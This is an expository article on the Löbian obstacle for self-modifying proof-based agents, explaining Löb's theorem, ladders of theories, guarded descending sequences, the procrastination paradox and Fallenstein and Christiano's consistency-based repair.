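# The Löbian obstacle to self-trusting agents and the repairs proposed for it

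## What would it take for an agent to trust its successor?

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty in the theory of self-modifying agents, which are programs that can rewrite their own code or build other programs to act in their place. It arises for agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent should approve a successor only after proving that the successor will act well. If the successor also relies on proofs, the agent has to show that those proofs lead to true conclusions. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent mathematical theory cannot prove this about its own proofs. An agent therefore seems unable to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

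Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the obstacle in 2013, in a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They and others have since proposed a series of repairs. Whether each repair works and whether the repairs amount to progress are separate questions. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos judged progress by whether changes to a theory yield new confirmed content or only accommodate known difficulties.

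### Successors and tiling

In an example small enough to work by hand, a computer has two registers, memory cells that each hold a whole number. If the two numbers end up with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, the outcome is worth 20 units. Leaving the registers alone is worth 0, and any other setting is worth -1,000. The answer is 2 and 6, but an agent that had to guess would do better to leave the registers alone unless its guess had more than a 98 per cent chance of being right.

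The first agent, A1, can write to the registers itself or build a second agent, A0, to do it. Self-modification can be treated the same way, because when A1 rewrites its own code it creates a new program, and it has to decide beforehand whether to let that program run. The reasoning is the same whether the new program replaces A1 or works beside it, so "successor" covers both cases. *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 research proposal, notes that people who work on the problem usually picture the two agents as one agent at different times.

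In *Tiling agents theory* (2016), Yudkowsky compares agents that build close copies of themselves to repeating tiles on a plane. A design tiles if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, so the pattern can repeat without end. The goal is part of the pattern, so a successor that reasoned like A1 but wanted a different sum in the registers would break it. Later writers also apply the word to single properties. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say an agent's properties tile when the agent maintains them over time.

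The problem of trusting a copy matters even though the point of self-modification is improvement, because a copy is easier to approve than an improved successor. If the successor could prove everything A1 can and more, A1 would have to accept every proof it would accept from a copy, plus the additional ones.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky (2013) defended basing the model on proof by arguing that errors accumulate. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the agent has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand rewrites without one. A proof from true axioms adds no such independent risk at each step, and a program that edits itself does so inside a computer chip, which is deterministic enough for proofs about it to make sense. The paper uses first-order logic, the standard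 formal language of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is", because logicians already have methods for reasoning about proofs in it. Yudkowsky conceded that first-order logic fits most real environments poorly.

In the discussion under the post, he described the paper's aim as "inventing a simple formalism and confronting a crisp difficulty". The paper was not a prediction that the difficulty would block AI, nor a design for one. He also did not think that a realistic agent would be the same formalism with probabilities and computing limits added. He used chess as a comparison, saying that describing a program that would play perfectly with infinite computing power is far from being able to build Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, but that someone who cannot describe even that program is too confused about chess to build one with limited computing power.

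Several readers of the post were not persuaded. One doubted that anything like the obstacle would come up in practice. Another expected more basic work on AI to produce the solution. A third, who shared the paper's general aims, thought it too strong to say that anyone who could not solve these toy problems must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. When someone asked for a concrete case where the obstacle would cause a problem, a defender of the work suggested an agent that can kill itself in exchange for $10. If the agent has no grounds to expect good results from its own future operation, it has no reason to refuse.

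The chess comparison has a weakness, and Yudkowsky said he could not be certain that it carried over. A limited chess program plays by the same rules as an unlimited one, but a realistic agent might never base its decisions on proofs. In that case, the toy problem could be a different problem from the agent's own rather than a simplified version of it.

### Theories, proofs and the box

In logic, a theory is a fixed set of axioms together with rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines, so a computer can check any proof line by line. A computer can also search for a proof of a statement by going through all possible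 lists in order. The search eventually finds a proof if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever.

The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers from 0 upwards. Seven of its axioms fix how adding one, addition and multiplication behave. The rest are instances of induction, one for each formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and if it holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. "PA proves φ" means that there is a proof of φ from PA's axioms. For example, PA proves in a few lines that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. An agent in the register world needs a theory T that contains PA and also describes the machine, including what each instruction does to the registers.

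To approve a successor that uses proofs, an agent has to reason about proofs, but PA has symbols only for numbers. Kurt Gödel solved this problem in 1931 by coding formulas as numbers. For example, if "0" is assigned 1 and "=" is assigned 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. One way to turn a sequence into a single number is to use its members as exponents on the primes in order, which gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the sequence, and so the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number too. "p codes a proof of the formula with code x" is then a relation between two numbers, which arithmetic can express. Logicians write it Proof(p, x).

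The provability predicate follows from this. It expresses "φ is provable in T" as "there is a number p such that Proof(p, x)", where x is the code of φ. The usual abbreviation is □φ, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* reads as "φ is provable in T". "T proves φ" is a statement about T made from outside T, whereas □φ is a sentence in T's own language that T may or may not prove.

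Löb picked out three properties of the predicate that do most of the work in arguments about it:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

In words, if T proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. If an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half. T can also prove that if a statement is provable, then it is provable that the statement is provable. None of these three conditions allows an inference from □φ to φ.

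### Consistent is not the same as sound

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An agent needs its theory to be at least consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that writing 1 and 1 into the registers achieves the goal. In T, the consistency of T is written ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a plainly false statement such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

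Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. A theory of arithmetic is sound if everything it proves is true of the actual whole numbers. A comment in the forum discussion *Löb’s theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* gives the classic example of a consistent but unsound theory, which is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If a contradiction followed from these axioms, PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The new theory is therefore consistent, but it is unsound because its extra axiom is false.

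An agent using such a theory could fail without ever contradicting itself. Suppose it considers a successor that searches PA's proofs for a contradiction and writes 2 and 6 into the registers as soon as it finds one. The theory proves that a contradiction exists, so it also proves that the search will end and the successor will reach the goal. In fact the search never ends and the registers don't change. The agent has validly proved something false from consistent axioms. So before it can rely on a successor's proofs, it needs some assurance that their conclusions are true.

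The soundness schema expresses that assurance in T's own language. It is the list of all sentences of the form

□φ → φ

with one entry for each sentence φ: "if φ is provable, then φ". It has to be a list. The single sentence "everything provable is true" would need a formula that picks out the true sentences, and T's language cannot contain one, a result known as Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. Consistency is one entry on the list. Put ⊥ for φ and the result is □⊥ → ⊥, which amounts to ¬□⊥.

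The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on provability logic points out that every sentence PA proves is true of the whole numbers. Each instance of PA's soundness schema is therefore true, but that does not settle whether PA can prove it.

### The rule of action

The agents that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe have a goal G that either holds or fails. In the register world, G is the statement that the registers hold numbers with sum 8 and product 12. The default outcome is that the registers stay untouched. Safe(b) is the statement "if the agent takes action b, then either G holds or the default outcome stands". An agent takes b only if it has found a proof of Safe(b). If it finds none, it does nothing and gets 0.

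A1 can justify its actions when it acts alone. It proves from its description of the machine that a certain instruction leaves 2 and 6 in the registers, and from arithmetic that these numbers have the right sum and product. G follows, so A1 may act. The product of 3 and 5 is 15, which is wrong, so a sound theory contains no proof that writing them is safe. The rule requires only a proof of safety, so it permits actions that accomplish nothing, and a successor that stays idle forever passes as easily as one that fills in the registers.

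Building A0 is itself an action, so the rule covers it too. A1 needs a proof that if it builds A0, the result will be either G or the default. If A1 proved this by showing that A0 will write 2 and 6, and that 2 and 6 are correct, it would already have solved the problem and could write the numbers itself. A successor is worth building when it can find solutions that its builder has not found, so the builder cannot list the successor's actions in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle therefore requires that an agent be able to approve a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict. In the formalism, A1 may refer to A0's actions only in general statements that begin "for every action b".

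A1 can still examine A0's design. Suppose A0 follows the same rule as A1. By reading A0's code, A1 can prove:

for every action b, if A0 takes b, then □Safe(b).

Here Safe(b) concerns A0's actions, and the box refers to proofs in A0's theory. What A1 needs is the same statement without the box:

for every action b, if A0 takes b, then Safe(b).

Given the second statement, any action A0 takes leads to G or to the default. If A0 takes no action, the registers stay untouched, which is also the default. So building A0 is safe, and A1 may do it.

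Only the step from □Safe(b) to Safe(b) is missing, and for each action b that step is an instance of the soundness schema for A0's theory. Being able to take this step is all that "trust" means here. The LessWrong wiki entry *Tiling Agents*, from the forum where much of this work first appeared, defines trust for logical agents as the ability to prove formally that whatever conclusions later agents reach will be true.

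A1 needs the schema because it has to decide before A0 has proved anything, so it must accept in advance the conclusion of any proof A0 might find. If the proofs already existed, A1 could instead check each one line by line and, provided the two agents shared a theory, adopt its conclusion. When A0's theory is suitably weaker than A1's, A1 may be able to prove the instances of the schema it needs. When both agents use the same theory T, A1 has to prove those instances in T, and by Löb's theorem T proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it already proves.

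## How does Löb's theorem stop an agent from approving its equal?

Löb's theorem began as an answer to a question the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not provable in PA" and shown that PA doesn't prove it, so the sentence is true. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is provable in PA". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb showed three years later that it does. This follows from a general result that also applies to the soundness schema.

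### The two theorems

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic does not prove ¬□⊥. Löb's theorem concerns the same theories but covers every sentence φ:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem settles Henkin's question. His sentence H is equivalent to □H, so T proves □H → H and therefore proves H.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves X, then X" exactly when it can prove X itself, so the instances it can prove are useless for establishing X. For example, PA proves "if PA proves 2 + 6 = 8, then 2 + 6 = 8", but only because it proves 2 + 6 = 8. The statement "if PA proves 2 + 6 = 9, then 2 + 6 = 9" is also true, since PA doesn't prove 2 + 6 = 9. But PA can't prove this statement, because it would then also have to prove that 2 + 6 = 9.

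Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. That instance of the schema expresses consistency, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves ⊥. The proof of Löb's theorem below doesn't rely on Gödel's second theorem, so this derivation isn't circular.

### The proof, by way of Santa Claus

The argument has an informal ancestor, a version of Curry's paradox that seems to prove the existence of Santa Claus. Consider the sentence:

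If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists.

Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional it expresses holds, and we have already supposed its first half, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That conditional is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists.

Arithmetic cannot express this sentence, because Tarski's theorem rules out a formula for "true". But it does have a formula for "provable", and the paradox can be rebuilt with that formula using Gödel's diagonalization lemma. For any formula C(x), the lemma gives a sentence B that T proves equivalent to C applied to B's own code. Taking C(x) to be "if the formula with code x is provable, then φ" gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

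Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonalization lemma.
2. □L → □(□L → φ). Line 1 gives an implication from L to (□L → φ). By Löb's first condition that implication is provable, and by the second condition the box passes to both of its halves.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), by the second condition again, applied inside line 2.
4. □L → □□L, by the third condition.
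5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the assumption that T proves □φ → φ.
7. L, because line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. □L, from line 7 by the first condition.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

Lines 1 to 5 hold for any φ, true or false. They parallel the Santa Claus argument, but they show only that if L is provable, then φ is provable. The informal argument uses truth instead of provability, so supposing that its sentence is true leads directly to the conclusion that Santa Claus exists. The formal argument needs the assumption to get from □φ to φ, which it does at line 6. Without the assumption, the argument stops at line 5 without proving φ.

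### The step that A1 cannot take

In an expository note that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced, Patrick LaVictoire explained why a group working on AI kept citing a theorem from 1955. The theorem, he wrote, illustrates the basic self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. For A1 that output includes A0. When both agents use T, A1 can still prove by reading A0's code that A0 acts only on proofs of safety. The step that fails is the next one:

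for every action b, □Safe(b) → Safe(b).

This is the soundness schema for A0's theory, with a variable b that ranges over all actions. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) assumes the schema in this form, stating for each formula φ that "for every number n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n)".

Applying Löb's theorem to the form with a variable takes one extra step. If T proves that every action is safe, then T also proves each action safe, so □(for every b, Safe(b)) implies □Safe(b) for every b. The schema would then give Safe(b) for every b. T would therefore prove that if "every action is safe" is provable, then every action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe.

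In the register example, "every action" includes writing 3 and 5, so A0 would have a valid proof that doing so is safe. If it found that proof first, it would write them and lose 1,000 units. A sound theory has no such proof, so it cannot prove its own soundness schema. A1 can therefore verify every wire and instruction in A0 and still have no grounds for building it.

In the register world, A1 can avoid the obstacle when a finite calculation settles whether an action succeeds. Suppose A0 may write its two numbers only after calculating that their sum is 8 and their product is 12. A1 can prove that the machine adds and multiplies correctly, so it can prove that any numbers A0 writes will be right. A1 doesn't need a soundness schema because A0 now acts on a calculation instead of a proof. This doesn't work for a goal such as "the registers never change again", which no finite amount of checking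 can confirm, so only a proof could give A0 a guarantee.

Fallenstein and Soares showed that the obstacle also arises without the crude all-or-nothing goal, for an agent that compares expected utilities (probability-weighted averages of how good the possible outcomes are). Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component called the suggester. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. A simple verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the fallback action if the proof contains an error. Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. But when the agent considers a successor built the same way on the same theory, it needs the soundness schema for that theory. Fallenstein and Soares point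 out that if T supplied the schema, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback, whatever it was, the worst possible policy.

### Why a stronger theory does not help

Löb's theorem establishes only that if T proves the instance for φ, then T proves φ. To conclude that T proves no instance for a false φ, one must also assume that T is sound. A commenter made this point in the discussion of *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a forum post on the same difficulty, in reply to a reader who had concluded that a serious AI needs a formal system with "more oomph than PA".

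So only inconsistent theories prove their whole soundness schema, and moving to a stronger theory doesn't change this. The proof above used the diagonalization lemma and Löb's three conditions, which hold for the standard theories that extend PA, including ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise most of their work. If A1 and A0 both move from PA to ZFC, they face the same problem, because ZFC doesn't prove its own soundness schema either.

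Giving the stronger theory to A0 alone doesn't help. Suppose A0's theory contains all the axioms of A1's theory T plus others, and T can prove that it does. Then whatever is provable in T is provable in A0's theory. If T proved the soundness schema for A0's theory, it would also prove the schema for itself, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a set of notes on mathematical logic, attributes the significance of Gödel's second theorem to this kind of consequence. David Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories such as ZFC inside a much weaker theory about finite strings of symbols, which Gödel's theorem implies is impossible.

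### A ladder that agents can only descend

The remaining option is to make A0's theory weaker. Adding the soundness schema for a sound theory T to T itself, as axioms, gives a theory T+1 that proves "for every n, if φ(n) is provable in T, then φ(n)" for each formula φ. An agent that reasons in T+1 can step from □Safe(b) to Safe(b) for a successor that reasons in T, and may build it. Löb's theorem doesn't block this step, because the box in the schema refers to proofs in T and the agent's own proofs are in T+1.

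T+1 cannot prove its own soundness schema, so an agent that wants to build a successor using T+1 must itself use T+2, which adds the schema for T+1, and so on. Fallenstein and Soares take ZFC as the bottom theory and give their agent the seventh theory above it. The agent can rewrite itself to use the sixth theory, then the fifth, and so on. After seven rewrites it is back at ZFC and cannot justify another rewrite by the same argument. Fallenstein and Soares show that all the theories in this sequence are consistent, assuming ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite set of a size that ZFC alone cannot prove to exist. They write that the solution does not seem "particularly satisfactory".

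The obvious improvement is to start the agent at an infinite level. The ordinals extend the whole numbers by continuing the count past every finite number. The first ordinal after the finite numbers is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω² and ω^ω. The theory T+ω has all the axioms of T+1, T+2 and every other finite level. An agent at T+ω can approve a successor at any finite level, such as T+1,000,000,000, because it has the soundness schema for that level.

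But the successor must reason in a definite theory below T+ω, so the agent has to choose a finite level n for it, and at most n further generations can follow. An agent at T+(ω+1) can put off this choice by one generation, by building a successor at T+ω. Starting at ω·2 or ω² allows more such postponements. In general, an agent at ordinal α can use this method to build only agents at ordinals below α. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, because any nonempty collection of ordinals has a least member and an endless descent would not. So every chain of successors ends, though for an infinite α there is no limit in advance on how long it may be.

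Logicians studied these ladders of theories long before anyone applied them to agents, but they wanted to learn how much more could be proved by moving up. In 1939 Alan Turing investigated theories extended along the ordinals, to see how much of what Gödel's theorems put out of reach could be recovered. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that adding the soundness schema at each step, in the form with a variable, eventually yields every true sentence of arithmetic, provided one describes the ordinals along the way in the right manner.

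The finite chain is a weak reason to predict that real machines would have to stop rewriting themselves. An agent that started a billion levels up and rewrote itself once a second would take about 32 years to run out of levels, and it could easily start at a number so large that its hardware would fail first. But from the first rewrite, every successor must be weaker than its builder, and an agent that modifies itself presumably wants to get better.

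### What is lost on each step down

The weakness is a real loss of mathematical ability, and Goodstein sequences give a concrete case. Take a whole number and write it in powers of 2, writing any exponents in powers of 2 as well. The number 4 is 2². To get the next term, change every base 2 into a 3 and subtract 1, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Now write 26 in powers of 3, as 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. Change the base from 3 to 4 and subtract 1 again:

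2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41.

The next two terms are 60 and 83. The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 also reaches 0, even though its early terms keep growing, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every sequence of this kind reaches 0. The proof replaces the base in each term with ω, so the terms 4, 26 and 41 become ω^ω, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't affect the ordinal, because ω has already replaced the base, but subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. The ordinals therefore descend even as the numbers grow. A descending sequence of ordinals has to stop, which is also why chains of successors end.

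In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. For any particular starting number PA does prove that the sequence reaches 0. It even proves the general fact that it can do this:

for every n, □(the sequence from n reaches 0).

Proving Goodstein's theorem requires removing the box, the same step that A1 needed for Safe(b). PA+1 can take this step and prove the theorem because it has the soundness schema for PA, with a variable for n.

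Suppose A1 reasons in PA+1 and has approved a successor, A0, that reasons in PA. Either agent can start a program that runs the Goodstein sequence from whatever number a user later types in, and the goal is for the program to always finish. A1 can prove that it will, so A1 may start it. A0 can prove this for any particular number it examines, but has no proof that covers an input it hasn't yet seen. Under its rule of action, A0 must therefore do nothing, although A1 would have started the program.

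Each step down the ladder loses some theorems, though which ones depends on the level. At the least, T+(n+1) proves that T+n is consistent, which by Gödel's second theorem T+n itself cannot prove. A0 is therefore not the equal of A1, although the difference probably matters little in practice for a short chain with a strong theory at the bottom. Every agent in such a chain keeps at least the bottom theory, and few practical problems depend on Goodstein's theorem or anything else so far beyond PA.

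### Two different complaints

People who discuss the obstacle often conflate two objections to this agent. The first is the practical objection that the chain of successors cannot continue forever if each must use a weaker theory from the ladder. The second concerns the agent's trust in itself. A1 can check any proof in T that it is shown, and it accepts and acts on each one, but it cannot prove in general, before seeing the proofs, that accepting proofs in T is a good policy.

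Someone might find an endless sequence of theories in which each proves the soundness schema for the next, at least for the statements that matter. The chain of successors would then never run out, but Löb's theorem would still prevent each agent in it from endorsing its own theory.

The complaint about self-endorsement is easy to misread as a demand for evidence. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* observes that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so even if a consistent theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would give nobody a reason to believe it. Löb strengthened the point by showing that his theorem can itself be proved inside PA:

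□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

With ⊥ in place of φ, this becomes "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent". An agent that reasons in PA can therefore prove in advance that a successful self-endorsement would mean its reasoning is inconsistent. A1's rule of action permits it to build something only after a proof, and no consistent theory provides the proof it would need to build a copy of itself.

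Unlike the agent, Fallenstein and Soares reason from outside T when they argue that their suggester and verifier do at least as well as the fallback, and they rely on the belief that T is sound. They would like the agent to justify its successor by the same argument they used to justify the agent. If they give the agent their belief as axioms, it moves up to T+1, where it can approve agents that use T but not agents that use T+1. The problem also arises when the agent keeps its code, since in their model leaving the code unchanged is no different in principle from rewriting it. Unless continuing unchanged is the fallback, which needs no proof, the agent has to justify its own continued operation in the same way as it would justify another agent's.

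*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, a post on LessWrong, denies that any of this is a real problem. On its account, an agent's trust in its own logic is a metalogical belief, a belief about the logic that doesn't have to be one of its theorems, so the agent doesn't need to prove it. This is a fair answer to part of the complaint about self-endorsement, because A1 does rely on T without a proof that T is reliable, as human mathematicians do with their own logic.

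It is less clear that this answer lets A1 build A0. A commenter objected that the proofs in the original paper still seem to work, and asked how the metalogical belief interacts with everything else, since the post does not simply add it to the axioms. This matters because A1 builds A0 only if it finds a proof that doing so is safe, and a belief that plays no part in proofs cannot help it find one. If the belief is added to T as an axiom, Löb's theorem applies to it. The other option is to change the rule of action so that A1 may build a successor on some basis other than a proof in T, but a proposal of this kind would have to specify the new rule and argue that it is safe.

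## Can each agent trust a slightly weaker successor without end?

An agent on the ladder of theories T+n runs out of successors because the ladder has a bottom. The first repair in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper removes the bottom by using an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., all containing PA, in which each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. The first agent reasons in T₀, its successor in T₁, and so on. Each theory is weaker than the one before it. T₀ proves everything T₁ proves, because it can verify any proof in T₁ and then use the schema to adopt the conclusion. T₀ also proves the soundness schema for T₁, which T₁ cannot prove if it is consistent. But no theory in the sequence is weaker than PA, and the chain has no last successor.

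### Why the obvious definition collapses

The obvious definition lets each Tₙ be PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, but every theory defined this way is inconsistent. To see why, let X be the statement "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves X. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. It also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because consistency is an instance of the soundness schema. Every Tₙ therefore proves a contradiction, so X is true if PA proves it.

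PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □X → X, where □X means that PA proves X. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X. Since PA proves only truths, all the theories are inconsistent.

Replacing the schema with a bare statement of consistency doesn't help, because that is the only instance of the schema the argument uses. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit a general result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. If a program can list an endless sequence of consistent theories extending PA, then PA cannot prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, even if each one does.

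The collapse also affects attempts to build the sequence from truth instead of provability. The forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers an infinite series of truth predicates, each of which applies to sentences containing the later ones. The simplest form of this system implies the unguarded sequence of theories above, so it fails too.

### A condition that no known number violates

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff put a condition in front of the schema. Let Guard(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". Then Tₙ consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

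Guard(n) → for every x, if φ(x) is provable in Tₙ₊₁, then φ(x).

If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume, every number satisfies the guard, and PA can prove this for any particular n by decoding n and checking it line by line. T₅ therefore proves Guard(5) and obtains the soundness schema for T₆, and likewise at every other index. But PA cannot prove that Guard(n) holds for all n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. So PA also cannot prove in general that each theory obtains the schema for the next, and the argument that showed the unguarded theories to be inconsistent fails.

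That leaves open whether some other argument yields a contradiction. Łełyk and Walsh present a closely parallel construction by the logician Albert Visser, together with a proof of consistency that also works here. The proof starts inside ZFC, with the supposition that ZFC is inconsistent. Some number n is then the smallest that codes a contradiction, and Guard(n) fails. Tₙ has no usable axiom beyond PA, so it is equivalent to PA. Its predecessor Tₙ₋₁ is PA plus the soundness schema for PA, which is the theory PA+1. Counting back to the start, T₀ is PA+n, an ordinary level of the ladder, and ZFC proves that all of those levels are consistent. So ZFC proves:

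if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent.

Equivalently, if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it was, and so prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is consistent too. The consistency of the later theories follows one at a time. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, so if T₁ contained a contradiction, T₀ could also prove that T₁ is inconsistent, and T₀ would itself be inconsistent.

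### The price of the guard

The theories are consistent but not sound, because each of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent. To see why, suppose we add the axiom "ZFC is consistent" to every theory in the sequence. All the guards then hold. By the soundness schema, if Tₙ₊₁ proved ZFC inconsistent, ZFC would be inconsistent, contradicting the new axiom. So the enlarged Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ doesn't refute the new axiom, which means that the enlarged Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA can prove this for all n at once, so the collapse returns and all the enlarged theories are inconsistent. Since adding the axiom to Tₙ produces a contradiction, the original Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

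Each theory in the 2013 sequence thus proves that the next one is sound, although it is not. An agent reasoning in T₀ could therefore approve a successor that waits for a contradiction in ZFC, just as an agent using PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" could approve one that waits for a contradiction in PA.

### The button that nobody presses

In a 2013 note, Yudkowsky gave the difficulty a more intuitive form, the procrastination paradox. A line of agents has the goal of getting any one of them to press a button. Each agent in turn either presses it or leaves it to the next. An agent waits only if it finds a proof, within a fixed time limit, that some later agent will press the button.

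Suppose agent n reasons in Tₙ and has the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. It can argue as follows:

1. Agent n+1 will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses, then some agent after n presses.
3. If it waits, it has found a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that some agent after n+1 will press.
4. By the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, some agent after n+1 does press.
5. Either way, some agent after n presses the button.

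So agent n may wait. The argument doesn't depend on n, so every agent waits and nobody ever presses the button. Each theory proves the false statement that a later agent will press it, which also shows that the theories in the 2013 sequence cannot be sound.

The problem arises in step 4, which applies the schema to a statement that something happens at some unspecified time. Step 3 gives agent n a proof somewhere in its successor's theory, but that proof need not name the agent that presses.

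Fallenstein and Soares derive the paradox in their model of an agent with a fallback policy. The fallback, pressing now, is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the same agent obtains at the next step. If the agent's theory contains its own soundness schema, it proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Löb's theorem already shows that such a theory is inconsistent, but they include the example because the informal argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, whatever form that reasoning takes. They note that versions of it had already exposed problems in two attempts to avoid the obstacle, one of which used probabilities.

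The paradox disappears if time is finite. If the universe ends after a million steps, the last agent has nobody to leave the button to, so it presses. The agent before it can then safely wait, and so can all the others. A deadline written into the goal also removes the paradox, as does a preference for earlier success. Suppose a press at each step is worth only 90 per cent of a press one step earlier. An agent that knows its successor will do at least as well as pressing on its own turn is guaranteed only 0.9 by waiting, so it presses now for 1. These remedies work for the button, but they change the problem by bounding the time or the value of delay. A human who understood the original problem would see that waiting forever fails, but the agent's proofs lead it to the opposite conclusion.

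### Too little trust and too much

Fallenstein and Soares present their result as a dilemma. An agent without the soundness schema for its successor's theory faces the Löbian obstacle. Adding the schema lets the agent justify safe rewrites, but also lets it justify putting off an important task forever.

Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot prove that a successor using the same theory will get the button pressed, so it falls back on pressing the button itself. Any repair that increases trust must therefore be checked against the procrastination paradox as well as Löb's theorem.

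The dilemma also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as an agent whose fallback is to carry on as the same kind of agent. It cannot approve another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. It also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent verifier would accept a proof of anything, so by carrying on the machine might by luck accept a proof in favour of the best possible policy, and no alternative could do better than that.

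### Keeping the theories sound

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a middle position between full trust and none. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, replaces the soundness schema with a single claim of consistency. Each Tₙ is now PA plus the axiom

Guard(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

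The guard is the same as before, and so is the consistency proof, except that the finite levels now add consistency statements instead of soundness schemas. These theories are also sound. The only axiom Tₙ adds to PA states that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if the guard holds. Since Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, this axiom is true, so all of Tₙ's axioms are true and it proves only truths.

Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is enough to trust its proofs of one useful class of statements, called Π₁. These have the form "for every number t, P(t)", where a bounded calculation settles P(t) for each t. "The registers never change again" is Π₁, because a computer can check whether they have changed by any given step. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves a false Π₁ statement. Some number is then a counterexample, and Tₙ₊₁ can prove by calculation that it is one, so Tₙ₊₁ proves both the statement and its negation. Therefore,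 if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, all its Π₁ theorems are true, and Tₙ can prove this implication.

An agent that uses this sequence can approve successors without end as long as its goals are Π₁. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", which is Π₁ if the world is computable, because a bounded calculation then shows whether it has been destroyed by time t. The button goal, "some agent presses the button", is an existence claim, and a consistent theory can prove false existence claims, as the 2013 sequence does. Even if agent n knew that its successor had a proof that someone will press, it couldn't conclude that anyone will. The proof doesn't justify waiting, so agent n presses.

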